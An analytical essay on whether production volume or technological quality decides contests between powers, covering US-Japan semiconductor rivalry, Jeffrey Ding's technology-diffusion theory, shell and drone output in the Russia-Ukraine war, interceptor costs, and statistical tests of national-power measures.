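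The board's argument was weakest in predicting that the United States would lose its lead in other chips after losing it in DRAM. By the board's own comparison, the United States was ahead in custom designs and in microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. The board expected Japan to close these gaps because all chips relied on similar manufacturing methods. But a microprocessor's value depends far more on its design and the software written for it, and the United States kept its lead in both.

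### Why the American industry recovered

In a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, Japan promised to stop dumping chips and to help foreign firms win 20% of its home market within five years. In March 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan had broken the agreement and announced 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

The price rules probably did more harm than good. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, points out that the rules set a minimum price for memory chips everywhere except Japan. This guaranteed high profits to memory makers, about 90% of which were Japanese, and raised costs for the American computer makers that bought from them.

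The market target is harder to dismiss. The foreign share of the Japanese market rose from about 10% in 1988 to 20.2% at the end of 1992. Japan bought roughly a third of the world's chips, so those ten points equaled about three points of the world market, as much as the whole American gain between 1988 and 1995. *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, a 1996 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues that the agreement had little to do with the American recovery. That seems too strong, although Japanese buyers would have wanted more American microprocessors even without the agreement.

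The board's main proposal was a research institute funded jointly by chipmakers and the Pentagon. McCarten, in *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, put the cost of the board's full plan at $2 billion over five years and objected that the military was the wrong body to rescue a commercial industry. A smaller version became Sematech, a consortium of 14 American firms that received about $100 million a year from the Pentagon. Tani (谷, 2003), in *米国防省科学局レポート*, a Japanese research note on the board's report, credits Sematech with a large part in the American industry's recovery and says most experts agreed.

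Some evidence supports this. By 1991 yields had reached about 84% in the United States and 93% in Japan, which cut Japan's advantage in chips per wafer from 25% to 11%. American makers of chip-making equipment, which Sematech increasingly helped, also recovered. But American firms had been improving their memory chips since the Hewlett-Packard study, and better yields did not bring most of them back to DRAM.

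South Korea did more to end Japan's lead. Samsung started making 64K chips in 1983 with a design licensed from an American firm, Micron. It then used Japan's method, drawing on the group's other businesses to keep investing through the slump of 1985, and by 1992 it was the world's largest DRAM maker. In 1988, Japan's share of the chip market was 14 points larger than that of the United States. The gap had closed by 1995, but 11 of those points came from Japan's losses and only three from American gains. DRAM then made up over a quarter of all chip sales, so Korea's 30% share of DRAM equaled about eight points of the whole market. Japan's financial crash at the start of the 1990s also made it harder for Japanese firms to keep outspending their rivals.

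Intel was the biggest cause on the American side. It had sold the first commercially successful DRAM chip but left that business in 1985 to concentrate on microprocessors. IBM had chosen an Intel processor for its 1981 personal computer, and other firms copied the machine. Customers then bought programs that ran only on Intel's design, so they could not switch suppliers as buyers of memory could. Intel's share of world chip sales rose from under 5% in 1988 to about 9% in 1995, more than the American industry as a whole gained. Intel also made many of the extra chips that Japan bought from abroad, so the effects of the trade agreement and the microprocessor overlap.

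### Jeffrey Ding's theory

Intel's success explains how the American chip industry recovered, but chips were a small part of either economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain why Japan's economy as a whole failed to overtake America's. He argues that the advantage goes to the country that best spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, not to the one that dominates the most important new industries, as the "leading-sector" account holds. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, has uses in many industries, and works together with other inventions.

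| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| Source of advantage | Dominating invention and profits in a few new industries | Adopting a general-purpose technology across many industries |
| When growth comes | Soon after the breakthrough | Often decades later |
| Where growth comes | Mostly in the new industries | Across the economy |
| Most useful skills | Those of top scientists and inventors | Those of a large number of ordinary engineers |

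Adoption can matter more because it can reach more of the economy. Doubling productivity in an industry that makes up 4% of the economy raises total output by about 4%. A new technology that raises productivity by only 10% in industries that make up 70% of the economy raises total output by 7%.

Ding applies the theory to three industrial revolutions. In the first, Ding attributes Britain's rise more to the spread of machinery through many trades than to the usual explanation, its dominance of new industries such as cotton textiles. Britain had plenty of engineers and mechanics who could install and adapt machines, and mechanics' institutes taught them in night classes.

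The second case compares the United States with Germany in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Germany had the leading chemical industry and many of the best scientists, but the United States overtook Britain as the most productive economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which cut metal parts accurately enough to be interchangeable. American manufacturers used them for guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. They also applied basic chemical processes across many industries. American carmakers drew on this tradition of mass production in the Second World War.

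In the third industrial revolution, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, as a rising power should under the leading-sector account. Ding said in an interview with the Economic Innovation Group (EIG 2024) that Japanese productivity started at about 30% of the American level and at one point came within 5% of it. But Japan's service industries lagged. American universities trained many more software engineers, and computers spread faster through American offices, banks and shops. By the mid-1990s, the United States had more than twice as many personal computers per head as Japan. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity growth sped up less than ten years later.

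### What critics answer

Japan may have been too small to overtake the United States. David Kang makes this objection in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews to which Ding replied. Kang says Japan had about a third of America's population and would have needed three times its income per head to match its GDP. Japan's population was actually nearly half of America's, so it needed about twice the American income per head, which was still out of reach.

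Ding replies that power depends on size and efficiency together, as in Beckley's index, and that Japan in the early 1990s reached 71% of American GDP and 85% of American GDP per head. These figures can't both use the same prices, because together they imply that Japan had over four-fifths of America's population, when it had 48%. The 71% appears to use market exchange rates, at which the strong yen inflated Japan's GDP. If Japan had 85% of American GDP per head, its GDP was about 41% of America's, which puts the United States ahead by 2.9 to one on Beckley's index. Japan was thus a closer rival than the Soviet Union was in 1970, when the American lead was 3.6 to one, but it was not close to overtaking the United States.

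Kang's point about population explains why Japan's economy stayed smaller, but not why it stopped catching up in output per person. Kang blames politics and complacency for that. Japan grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019, which he attributes to its failure to make economic reforms. An ageing workforce and the financial crash also held it back. The Japanese case is good evidence against the leading-sector account, which predicted the wrong winner, but weaker evidence that slow adoption of computers was the reason, because there were so many other causes. The American boom doesn't fit Ding's theory perfectly, since a good part of the faster productivity growth after 1995 came from the industries that made computers and chips.

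The other reviewers mostly ask whether the theory can predict anything. Daniel Drezner complains that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in retrospect, and that no politician will plan for benefits that arrive decades later. Ding answers the first complaint by citing research that tries to identify such technologies early by counting how many different fields mention them in patents. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know in advance which kinds of schools and training spread a technology well, because otherwise any country's training can be called effective once the technology has spread. Ding concedes that he does not specify this, but says that although training changed from night classes to computer science degrees, in each case it gave many people the engineering skills to use the new technology. This is a fair description of the past, but it leaves the theory hard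 to test on a current contest.

### Trade with an ally

Japan was also an American ally. It relied on American forces for protection and spent only about 1% of its GDP on defence, so the two governments were not preparing to fight each other. This reliance gave Washington unusual influence. Japan agreed to monitor its exporters' prices and to help foreign firms sell in its market, which the Soviet Union would never have done for the United States.

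The alliance also made it much less dangerous to fall behind in volume. American computer makers could buy memory chips from Japan, and later from Korea, and put their own effort into processors and software, whereas an army that runs out of tanks cannot buy more from the enemy. The Defense Science Board called Japan an essential ally but feared that Japanese firms might keep their best chips for their own computers. In 1989 the Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara wrote that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States, but the Japanese government never tried to do so.

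## Shells and drones in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 hoping to win within days. When its attack on Kyiv failed, the war became one of attrition, and artillery caused most of the casualties. NATO's members, most of which supply Ukraine, together have more than 20 times Russia's GDP at market exchange rates and roughly ten times after adjusting for Russia's lower prices. Yet Russia made more shells than all of them combined in 2024, and almost certainly in 2025 too.

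### Shell output since 2021

| Million rounds a year | Start of the war | 2024 | 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, all large-calibre rounds | 0.4 | 4.5 | 7.0 | – |
| Russia, howitzer shells only | – | About 3 | 3.4 | – |
| Europe, capacity | 0.3–0.4 | – | 2.0 | – |
| United States | 0.17 | – | – | 0.43 (March 2026) |
| All NATO | – | 1.5 | Just over 2 (capacity) | 4 (capacity forecast for 2027) |

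The Russian totals are Estonian intelligence estimates reported in Defense News' *Estonian spies believe Europe's collective deterrence push is working* (2026) and Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia ramps up shell production in preparation for next war* (2026). The European figures come from Abramovych's *НАТО наростить виробництво артилерійських снарядів до 4 мільйонів на рік* (Абрамович, 2026) and Kyiv Independent's *Europe boosts artillery ammunition production sixfold in 2 years, NATO chief says* (2025). The American figures are monthly rates from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026), multiplied by 12. The 2024 estimates for NATO and for Russian howitzer shells come from Defence Industry Europe's *NATO now producing more ammunition than Russia, says Secretary General Mark Rutte* (2025). The other NATO figures come from a July 2026 speech by Rutte (NATO, 2026).

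Russia's seven million rounds include 2.3 million mortar rounds, 800,000 rounds for tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, and 500,000 rockets. The Western figures cover only artillery shells, so the fair comparison for 2025 is between 3.4 million Russian shells and a little over two million for NATO. Even that favours NATO, because its figure is annual production capacity rather than actual output. The Estonian estimates, published in February 2026, contradict Rutte's statement in November 2025 that the alliance had overtaken Russia. Other estimates of Russian output in 2024 range from two million to 4.5 million. The highest probably includes mortar rounds and rockets, since it matches the Estonian total for all types.

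An army can fire more than its factories make only while its stocks last. *Russia's munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer* (Meneguzzo, Minniti and Pili, 2026) therefore compares what an army fires with production plus imports, and treats stocks as a temporary supplement. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service estimates in *Russia expands large calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* that Russia had up to 20 million rounds in store before the invasion. In the spring of 2022 it fired up to 60,000 a day, a rate that would have emptied its stores in 11 months. Its guns have since fired 10,000 to 15,000 a day. In 2025 Russia made about 17,000 rounds a day, excluding ammunition for tanks and fighting vehicles. At these rates, it could have stored between 700,000 and 2.5 million rounds that year, not counting shells from North Korea.

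### Why richer countries took so long

Canada and the European members of NATO were held back less by money than by a shortage of factories, machines and explosives, which take years to build up on any budget. By the Estonian estimate, Russia's seven million rounds cost $12.6 billion, or $1,800 each. These countries raised their defence spending by far more than that in 2025 alone, by $90 billion according to AFP's *More cash, not enough weapons* (2026) and by $139 billion according to NATO.

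They also started from very little. Before the war the United States made 14,000 155 mm shells a month. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) reports that it then gave Ukraine more than three million. That is about 18 years of output at the old rate. The quickest way to make more was to run existing plants for more hours a day. The army's plant at Scranton, Pennsylvania, went from one shift to three, according to Defense One (2025). Russia also began with idle capacity, apparently much more of it, and then built new factories.

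Further growth needed new machinery. One plant forges the steel body of a shell and another fills it with explosive, and Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) identifies the steel bodies as the limit on American output. The army wanted 100,000 shells a month by October 2025. In March 2026 it was making 36,000. Breaking Defense lists the four plants that were supposed to supply the bodies:

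| Steel bodies per month | Planned | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |

(The army's 36,000 equals the output of the two Pennsylvania plants, so it presumably leaves out the Canadian one.)

The Mesquite plant cost the army $469 million. General Dynamics, which runs it, won the contract without competition in November 2022 and proposed to adapt machinery used for an older shell, because it was available immediately. The newer shell is longer and heavier. Forty months after winning the contract, the plant had not made one acceptable shell body, whereas Willow Run had reached full output in 37 months. General Dynamics is now replacing the machines with its own money, and the army has cut the plant's target to 20,000 a month.

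Explosives were scarce too. The United States closed its last TNT plant in the 1980s and then relied on imports, some of them from eastern Ukraine. It is also setting up its own production of nitrocellulose, an ingredient of every propellant. Guns wear out, and *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (Peck, 2026) reports Pentagon fears that the government's only barrel plant cannot keep up.

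Nobody had built spare capacity before the war because nobody would pay for it. *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition* blames the Pentagon's habit of spending only enough to meet its immediate needs, which encouraged contractors to rely on a single factory for each part. When the war came, the United States had to restart closed missile lines, and orders for shells ran two years behind. Companies also worry about being left with idle forges once the fighting stops. In November 2026, Congress's auditor found that the Pentagon still had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to its requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*). That same month, the German arms maker Rheinmetall cut its planned output from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million (Großwald, 2026, *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall's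 shell plan*), so NATO's forecast of four million may prove too high.

Countries that fight through an ally must also keep deciding to send it weapons. In the winter of 2023–24, a dispute in Congress held up American aid for about six months, while Russia was firing several times as many shells as Ukraine. In *Ukraine Solved Its Artillery Problem*, Axe (2026) considers this gap the main reason Ukraine could not hold its line in the east, where it lost the town of Avdiivka in February 2024.

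### Precise mass

Ukraine made up for some of the missing shells with drones. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, sees them as part of a wider change he calls "precise mass". In War on the Rocks, he and Joshua Schwartz argue that armies no longer have to choose between scale and sophistication. When the United States developed its precision weapons in the 1970s, few countries could make the electronics. Since then, phones and hobby drones have created a mass market for cameras, motion sensors, satellite-navigation receivers and small processors. Russia and Ukraine now get most of these parts from China. Even the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have used Iranian drone designs to attack ships in the Red Sea, costing shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars.

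Software matters so much because it costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose that a small drone costs $500 and that 15% of drones hit their targets, with jamming and pilot error causing most of the misses. A thousand drones then score 150 hits at about $3,300 each. A $100 processor can recognise the target and steer the drone over the last few hundred metres, and developers claim hit rates of 70 to 80% for such systems. At 75%, a thousand drones would score 750 hits at $800 each. Ukraine would need 5,000 drones without the processor to score as many. The developers' figures are probably optimistic for fog, smoke and decoys, but a much smaller improvement would still be worth the money.

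In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's output at 10 million drones a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Zelensky has an interest in a high number, but purchasing data show rapid growth, with deliveries to the defence ministry's procurement agency almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition* estimates American output at 20,000 to 30,000 drones a year, about one day's production at Zelensky's rate. That estimate dates from 2025, and the Pentagon has since ordered many more small drones.

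Most Ukrainian drones are small and fly no more than a few tens of kilometres, but Ukraine also makes nearly as many long-range drones as Russia. It was making about 300 of these a day, or 9,000 a month, in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence put Russia's output at 10,000 a month in October, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026), though this figure may include decoys. Ukraine has done this with an economy about a tenth the size of Russia's, helped by foreign money.

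Horowitz is right that a country can now field weapons that are both accurate and numerous. But once both sides have cheap guidance, it gives neither an advantage, and the contest depends on who makes more drones and who improves them faster.

### What it costs to stop a drone

Russia's main long-range drone, the Geran-2, is its version of the Iranian Shahed-136. It has a propeller, flies at about 180 kilometres an hour and carries at least 50 kilograms of explosive. Estimates of its price run from $20,000 to over $70,000, and $50,000 is a reasonable middle figure. The defender's cost depends on how often the interceptor hits:

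cost per drone stopped = price of interceptor ÷ chance of a hit

The table uses rounded recent prices and, for illustration, assumed hit rates.

| Interceptor | Price | Chance of a hit | Cost per drone stopped | Multiple of the drone's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile | $4 million | 90% | $4.4 million | 89 |
| AMRAAM missile | $1 million | 90% | $1.1 million | 22 |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | 50% | $6,000 | 0.12 |

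At these prices, 10,000 drones a month cost Russia $500 million. Stopping them all with AMRAAMs would cost $11 billion a month, or about $133 billion a year, nearly as much as the increase in European and Canadian defence spending that NATO reported for 2025.

This understates the missile's value, because a defender should compare its price with the damage it prevents. A missile that costs $1.1 million per kill is a good buy if the drone would otherwise have destroyed a $5 million transformer. Russia also pays for the drones that fail. If Ukraine stops 85% of drones, each one that gets through costs Russia $333,000.

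Supply limits Ukraine's use of interceptors more than price does. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 PAC-3 MSEs to all its customers in 2025. Ukraine needs them to stop ballistic missiles, which few of its other weapons can do. NV's intelligence sources say that Russia makes 110 ballistic missiles a month and has up to 700 in stock. If Ukraine fired two interceptors at each missile Russia makes in a month, it would use 220, more than four months of Lockheed's output at the 2025 rate.

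Russia seems to be exploiting this. By 27 August it had fired at least 1,858 missiles in 2026 (Shumlianskyi 2026, *How many more missiles does Russia have*), and after February it shifted from cruise missiles towards ballistic ones, which are harder to intercept. It has also ordered more than 100,000 drones for the year. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola 2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence sees the order as a deliberate attempt to exhaust the country's air defences. Interceptor drones have helped a lot by saving air-defence missiles for the targets that need them. But they can't stop ballistic missiles, they struggle against newer jet-powered drones, and they need radars and trained crews along the attackers' route.

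Other recent campaigns have also strained missile stocks. By the end of 2024 the US Navy had fired about 200 of its larger air-defence missiles, at $2 million to $4 million each, to protect ships in and around the Red Sea. In June 2025 Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel in 12 days. To help defend Israel, the United States fired some 150 THAAD interceptors, perhaps a quarter of its stock, at around $13 million each. Almost none of the Iranian drones got through, because they had to fly for hours over more than 1,000 kilometres, which gave Israeli and allied aircraft plenty of time to shoot them down. The United States then went to war with Iran in 2026, and Altman writes that heavy use of munitions made a long-standing worry about American stocks headline news.

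### Countermeasures and stockpiles

Guided weapons can quickly lose their accuracy. The American Excalibur shell, which steers by satellite and costs about $100,000, reportedly hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Within months, Russian jamming had cut this to about 6%, which raised the cost of each hit from about $143,000 to almost $1.7 million.

Jamming also cuts the radio link between a small drone and its pilot. Each side first responded by changing frequencies, and the other adjusted its jammers to match. In 2024 Russia began using drones that trail an optical fibre, and Ukraine soon did the same. Radio jammers can't affect the signal in the fibre, and the drone gives off no radio signal for the enemy to trace. But the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the range. Soldiers have hung nets over supply roads to catch these drones.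 Onboard target recognition also counters jamming by letting a drone fly its final seconds without its pilot, but camouflage and decoys can fool it.

Several of these advantages lasted only months, which makes a large stockpile of finished drones a poor investment. A country that had stored a million radio-controlled drones in 2023 would have found many of them useless by 2025. Shells stay useful longer, because jamming does not affect unguided shells and Russia could still fire ones that Soviet factories had made decades earlier. It makes more sense to store shells, explosives, motors and batteries, and to add radios and software to drones shortly before use. Factories also need to change designs within weeks, which Willow Run could not do. A country still needs enough finished weapons to survive until production rises, and the experience at Mesquite suggests that raising production can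 take years.

### Did drones only fill a gap?

Some soldiers and analysts doubt that other armies can learn much from the war. They think Ukraine turned to drones because it lacked shells and aircraft, and that a country with plenty of both would not need drones.

The record on shells only partly supports this. In March 2023 Ukraine asked the European Union for 250,000 shells a month, or three million a year. Axe estimates that Ukraine now needs about a million a year and says it gets them, half from its own factories. Ukraine bought far more drones in 2026 than in 2025, even as the shells arrived, which suggests that drones were more than a stopgap. They have probably taken over much of the work that Ukraine once wanted shells for. They have not completely replaced artillery, because a 155 mm shell carries several times as much explosive as most small drones and arrives within a minute or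 two in any weather.

The objection is stronger on air power. Ground-based missiles have kept both air forces away from most of the front, so drones do much of the scouting and bombing that aircraft would otherwise do. In June 2025, by contrast, Israel gained control of the air over western Iran within days and destroyed many missile launchers without losing a crewed aircraft. Precise mass therefore seems to matter most where neither side can control the air. That could easily happen again between two great powers, because both would have modern air defences. Russia's air force has also adopted precise mass. Its aircraft stay beyond the reach of most Ukrainian missiles and release old bombs fitted with cheap wings and satellite guidance.

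Ukraine uses long-range drones in place of a bomber force, and their results are hard to judge. Meneguzzo and colleagues cite evidence from September 2026 that Russian refineries were processing less oil and that Moscow had restricted fuel exports to protect supplies at home. In October, however, Russia's revenue from fossil fuel exports rose by 14% to €754 million a day, the highest since December 2022, while export volume hardly changed. This suggests that thousands of accurate drones a month have not yet cut off the money that pays for Russia's war, though it does not show that the attacks failed, because higher prices can offset the effect of refinery damage on revenue.

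## What decided the cases

The side with greater volume won some of these contests, and the side with higher quality won others. The table compares the eight cases, using the First Opium War for China and separate rows for the German weapons of 1944–45 and the American atomic monopoly.

| Contest | Led in volume | Led in quality | Length | Time to copy the leader's technology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
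| Britain and China, 1839–42 | China, in people and handicrafts | Britain | 3 years | Decades | Britain won |
| United States and Japan, 1941–45 | United States | Even at first, then the United States | Nearly 4 years | Longer than the war | United States won |
| Soviet Union and Germany, 1941–45 | Soviet Union | Germany, in most respects | Nearly 4 years | About 2 years for tanks | Soviet Union won |
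| German late-war weapons | Allies | Germany | Under a year | Mostly longer than the war | Germany lost |
| American atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Soviet Union, in troops in Europe | United States | 4 years | 4 years | Soviet Union kept Eastern Europe |
| Cold War | Soviet Union in steel and tanks, American alliance in total output | United States | Over 40 years | About 8 years for a computer | Soviet Union retreated, then broke up |
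| American precision weapons, 1977–91 | Soviet Union, three to one in tanks | United States | 6 weeks, against Iraq | Longer than the war | Iraq lost; never tested on the Soviet army |
| Japan and the United States in chips, 1975–95 | Japan, in memory | Japan in reliability, United States in processors | 20 years | Under 10 years for memory | United States drew level again |
| Russia and Ukraine, since 2022 | Russia in shells, nearly even in long-range drones | Mixed | Nearly 5 years so far | Months | Undecided |

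Four conditions account for most of the differences between the cases: how much time the contest allowed, how large the gap in quality was, how fast the rival could copy, and whether the new technology itself needed large-scale industry.

### The four conditions

Industrial mass takes time to matter, because in the first months a country can fight only with the weapons and crews it already has. In the Second World War, economic resources decided the outcome only from 1942, according to Broadberry and Harrison's *Economics of the World Wars* (2008). The First World War turned at the Marne in September 1914, when French and British troops stopped the German advance on Paris. After that, the larger coalition could win by holding out. Governments tend to expect shorter wars than they get. The Weekly Sift's *Phillips O'Brien's "War and Power"* (2026), a blogger's review of a later book by O'Brien,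 notes that every country entering the First World War had a plan for a quick victory. Such plans sometimes work, as Germany's did against France in 1940.

The war in Ukraine fits this condition poorly. NATO's members are together far richer than Russia and have had nearly five years to expand production, but Russia still made more shells in 2025. Time helps a richer side only if it starts building factories early, and countries that are not under attack have less reason to hurry.

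The outcome depends on how large the gap in quality is relative to the gap in numbers. In the First Opium War, the gap in quality was wide enough to make numbers almost irrelevant. The Me 262 was also much better than its opponents, but it achieved very little because so few Me 262s flew. Under Lanchester's laws, a side outnumbered 20 to one needs units 20 to 400 times as good to be evenly matched.

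When both sides can quickly copy a weapon, as with drones in Ukraine, the advantage goes to the one that makes more of it. Slower copying gives the inventor more time to use its lead, but the United States won few concessions from the Soviet Union during its atomic monopoly, partly because it had so few bombs for most of that time. The value of a technological lead therefore depends on whether it lasts long enough for the leader to turn it into usable force.

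The bomb is also the best example of a new technology that needed industrial mass, since most of the money went to uranium and plutonium plants. The microprocessor is the best counter-example, because the United States kept its lead in processors after losing most of the memory market. Intel still needed advanced factories, so this case shows only that a country can lead in a technology without leading in production volume.

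These conditions are useful for comparing cases, but they prove little. Even if each condition is either met or unmet, four conditions allow 16 combinations for only eight cases, so a historian could explain almost any set of outcomes afterwards. Larger samples allow a better test, but only of cruder measures.

### Beckley's test

Beckley used three measures of strength to check how often the stronger side won in 54 two-sided wars and 276 international disputes. The percentages below are his, and the approximate counts are calculated from them.

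| Measure of strength | Wars the stronger side won | Disputes the stronger side won |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% (37) | 64% (177) |
| CINC | 70% (38) | 64% (177) |
| GDP × GDP per head | 78% (42) | 70% (193) |

Beckley's index did better on both lists, but among the wars it was right in only four more cases than CINC and five more than GDP. At best, the index was right and GDP wrong in five wars, and the reverse never happened. Even that result could be luck, since five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in 16. If the two measures disagreed about 15 wars and the index was right in ten of them, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The lead of about 16 disputes is better evidence, but the 276 disputes are not all independent tests because many involve the same rivals.

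thirdwave's *The Power of Nations Code* (2021), a page on a programmer's personal site, reruns Beckley's data on a wider set of wars and finds a similar pattern. The index explains 26% of the variation in who won, compared with 12% for GDP and 7% for CINC. Among 141 pairs of opponents, the side with the higher score won 107 times, or 76%. Always picking the attacker, without any economic data, would have been right almost as often, since the attacker won 99 times, or 70%.

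The attackers' success reflects selection. Governments usually attack when they expect to win, often for reasons that economic totals leave out, such as an enemy army that is badly led or busy elsewhere. Countries that face a hopeless war often give way without fighting, so many of the most lopsided contests are missing from the list. The sample may therefore understate how much a very large economic lead helps.

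Limiting the test to wars between two countries also leaves out wars fought by coalitions, including both world wars and the Gulf War. The world wars are the strongest evidence that total output matters, so a test without them probably makes GDP look less useful than it was. Beckley had a sensible reason for the limit, since it is hard to say how much of an ally's economy to count when the ally sends only part of its army. But great powers have usually fought their biggest wars alongside allies.

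Beckley's argument also depends heavily on Russia and China. In each of the four long rivalries he examined in detail, one of them was the larger and poorer side, facing Britain, Japan, Germany or the United States. These are the cases in which his index differs most from GDP, and their outcomes may reflect how tsars, emperors and communist parties governed as much as the effects of poverty in general. The data for these cases are also poor, and the index magnifies any errors. For a given population, it rises with the square of GDP, so an estimate of Chinese GDP that is 20% too high makes the index 44% too high.

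Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, gives a modern example of how much such figures can change. When Nigeria updated its statistical methods in 2014, its GDP rose by 89% overnight. On Beckley's index, Nigeria would have become 3.6 times as powerful, although only the measurement had changed. Kitchen objects more fundamentally to any single score for national power, because money, ships and diplomats cannot substitute freely for one another and their value depends on the task. The United States failed in Vietnam, but few people would conclude that it was the less powerful country. A test like Beckley's counts such a war as an error in the measure, even though the weaker side may have won because it cared much more about winning.

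The evidence against CINC is stronger than Beckley's figures suggest. Kenkel and Carroll, in *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, report that the standard capability ratio, which compares two countries' CINC scores, is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes end. Beckley's 64% looks better, probably because most disputes end without a winner and his test measures only how well CINC picks the winner. A government deciding whether to start a dispute would also want to know how likely a stalemate is.

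### Who counts as a great power

In *Back to Bipolarity*, the political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) used a test that does not depend on wars. She took the countries that historians and political scientists agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990, and checked which measures identified the same countries. She expressed each country's score as a percentage of the score of the leading state, which was Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth.

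| Percentage of the leading state's level | Middle half of great powers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45 | 27 |
| GDP per head | 38–70 | 59 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 8–28 | 15 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 |
| Military personnel | 88–267 | 175 |

GDP and Beckley's index both separated the great powers from other countries, but GDP per head did not, because many small countries are rich and some great powers were fairly poor. Soviet income per head, for example, never exceeded 37% of the American level. GDP per head also does not show rich regions within a country, such as Beijing and Shanghai, where about 50 million people live and incomes are far above the Chinese average.

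Lind's results give no reason to prefer Beckley's index to plain GDP, since both passed the test. The test is also partly circular, because the scholars who drew up the list knew roughly how large each economy was. It identifies countries that could compete but doesn't predict which would win, since Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union were all on the list when they lost.

Her more useful finding is that a country can be far behind the leader and still be a serious rival. The typical great power had about a quarter of the leader's GDP and 15% of its score on Beckley's index. In 2023 China had 36% of the American score, and 130% of American GDP after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. Both figures are high by historical standards. A country also has to turn its economic strength into military strength before it counts in a war. In 1980 Japan scored 32% as high as the United States on the index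 but spent only 6% as much on its military.

The personnel figures are a reason not to treat all kinds of volume alike, since the typical great power had 75% more soldiers than the leading state.

### Why volume and productivity went together

Beckley's test treats size and income per head as separate factors, but in the world wars a high income also let a country make more weapons. Broadberry and Harrison call economic development a "multiplier of size". In 1913, for example, Britain had 46 million people, and its colonies, excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada, had 380 million. Their total outputs were about equal, but the colonies needed most of theirs to keep their own people alive, so Britain could use little of it against Germany.

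The First World War comes close to separating the two advantages. In November 1914, Britain, France and Russia together had 1.8 times the GDP of Germany and Austria-Hungary but only about 80% of their income per head, mainly because Russia was poor. By November 1918, the United States had replaced Russia, and the Allied great powers had 2.5 times their opponents' GDP and 1.6 times their income per head. Their lead on Beckley's index had grown from about 1.5:1 to more than 4:1.

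Harrison gives these totals for the whole war. The weapons are those of the main powers only.

| | Allies | Central Powers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers mobilised (millions) | 41.0 | 25.6 | 1.6 |
| Guns (thousands) | 59.9 | 82.4 | 0.7 |
| Rifles (millions) | 13.3 | 12.1 | 1.1 |
| Machine guns (thousands) | 656 | 319 | 2.1 |
| Aircraft (thousands) | 124.5 | 47.3 | 2.6 |
| Tanks | 8,919 | 100 | 89 |

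The Central Powers made more guns than the Allies but still lost. Broadberry and Harrison point out that the Allied lead grew with the complexity of the weapon, so it was largest in the newest technology. The same factories gave the Allies both volume and quality, and the production totals cannot show which mattered more.

Harrison also pooled data from both wars to see which countries shifted output to the war effort fastest, measured by the change in the share of GDP that went to government or military spending in the first full year of fighting. Among 14 cases, a country with twice the income per head of another shifted about 19 percentage points more, after allowing for distance from the fighting. If two such countries had the same total GDP and the poorer one shifted 15% of it, the richer one would shift about 34%, giving it more than twice as much extra to spend on the war. The main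 reason is that poorer countries had difficulty feeding their towns, a problem that also broke China's economy after 1937.

This result depends on treating the Soviet Union as an exception. Harrison's calculation includes a separate effect of about 32 percentage points for Stalin's command economy, which in practice removes the Soviet Union from the comparison. If the Soviet Union is treated as an ordinary country, the effect of income is no longer statistically significant. Stalin's collective farms are a good historical reason for the exception, but a rule that does not cover one of the war's two largest victors is a weak basis for prediction.

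Rich countries' total output also grew more during the wars. Income per head and the difference between the two wars together explain about three-fifths of the variation in this growth across 20 cases. But the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were both rich and far from the fighting, which makes the effects of income and distance hard to separate. Once Harrison allows for distance, the effect of income on growth largely disappears. American output may have risen because the country was rich, because no one could bomb it, or both.

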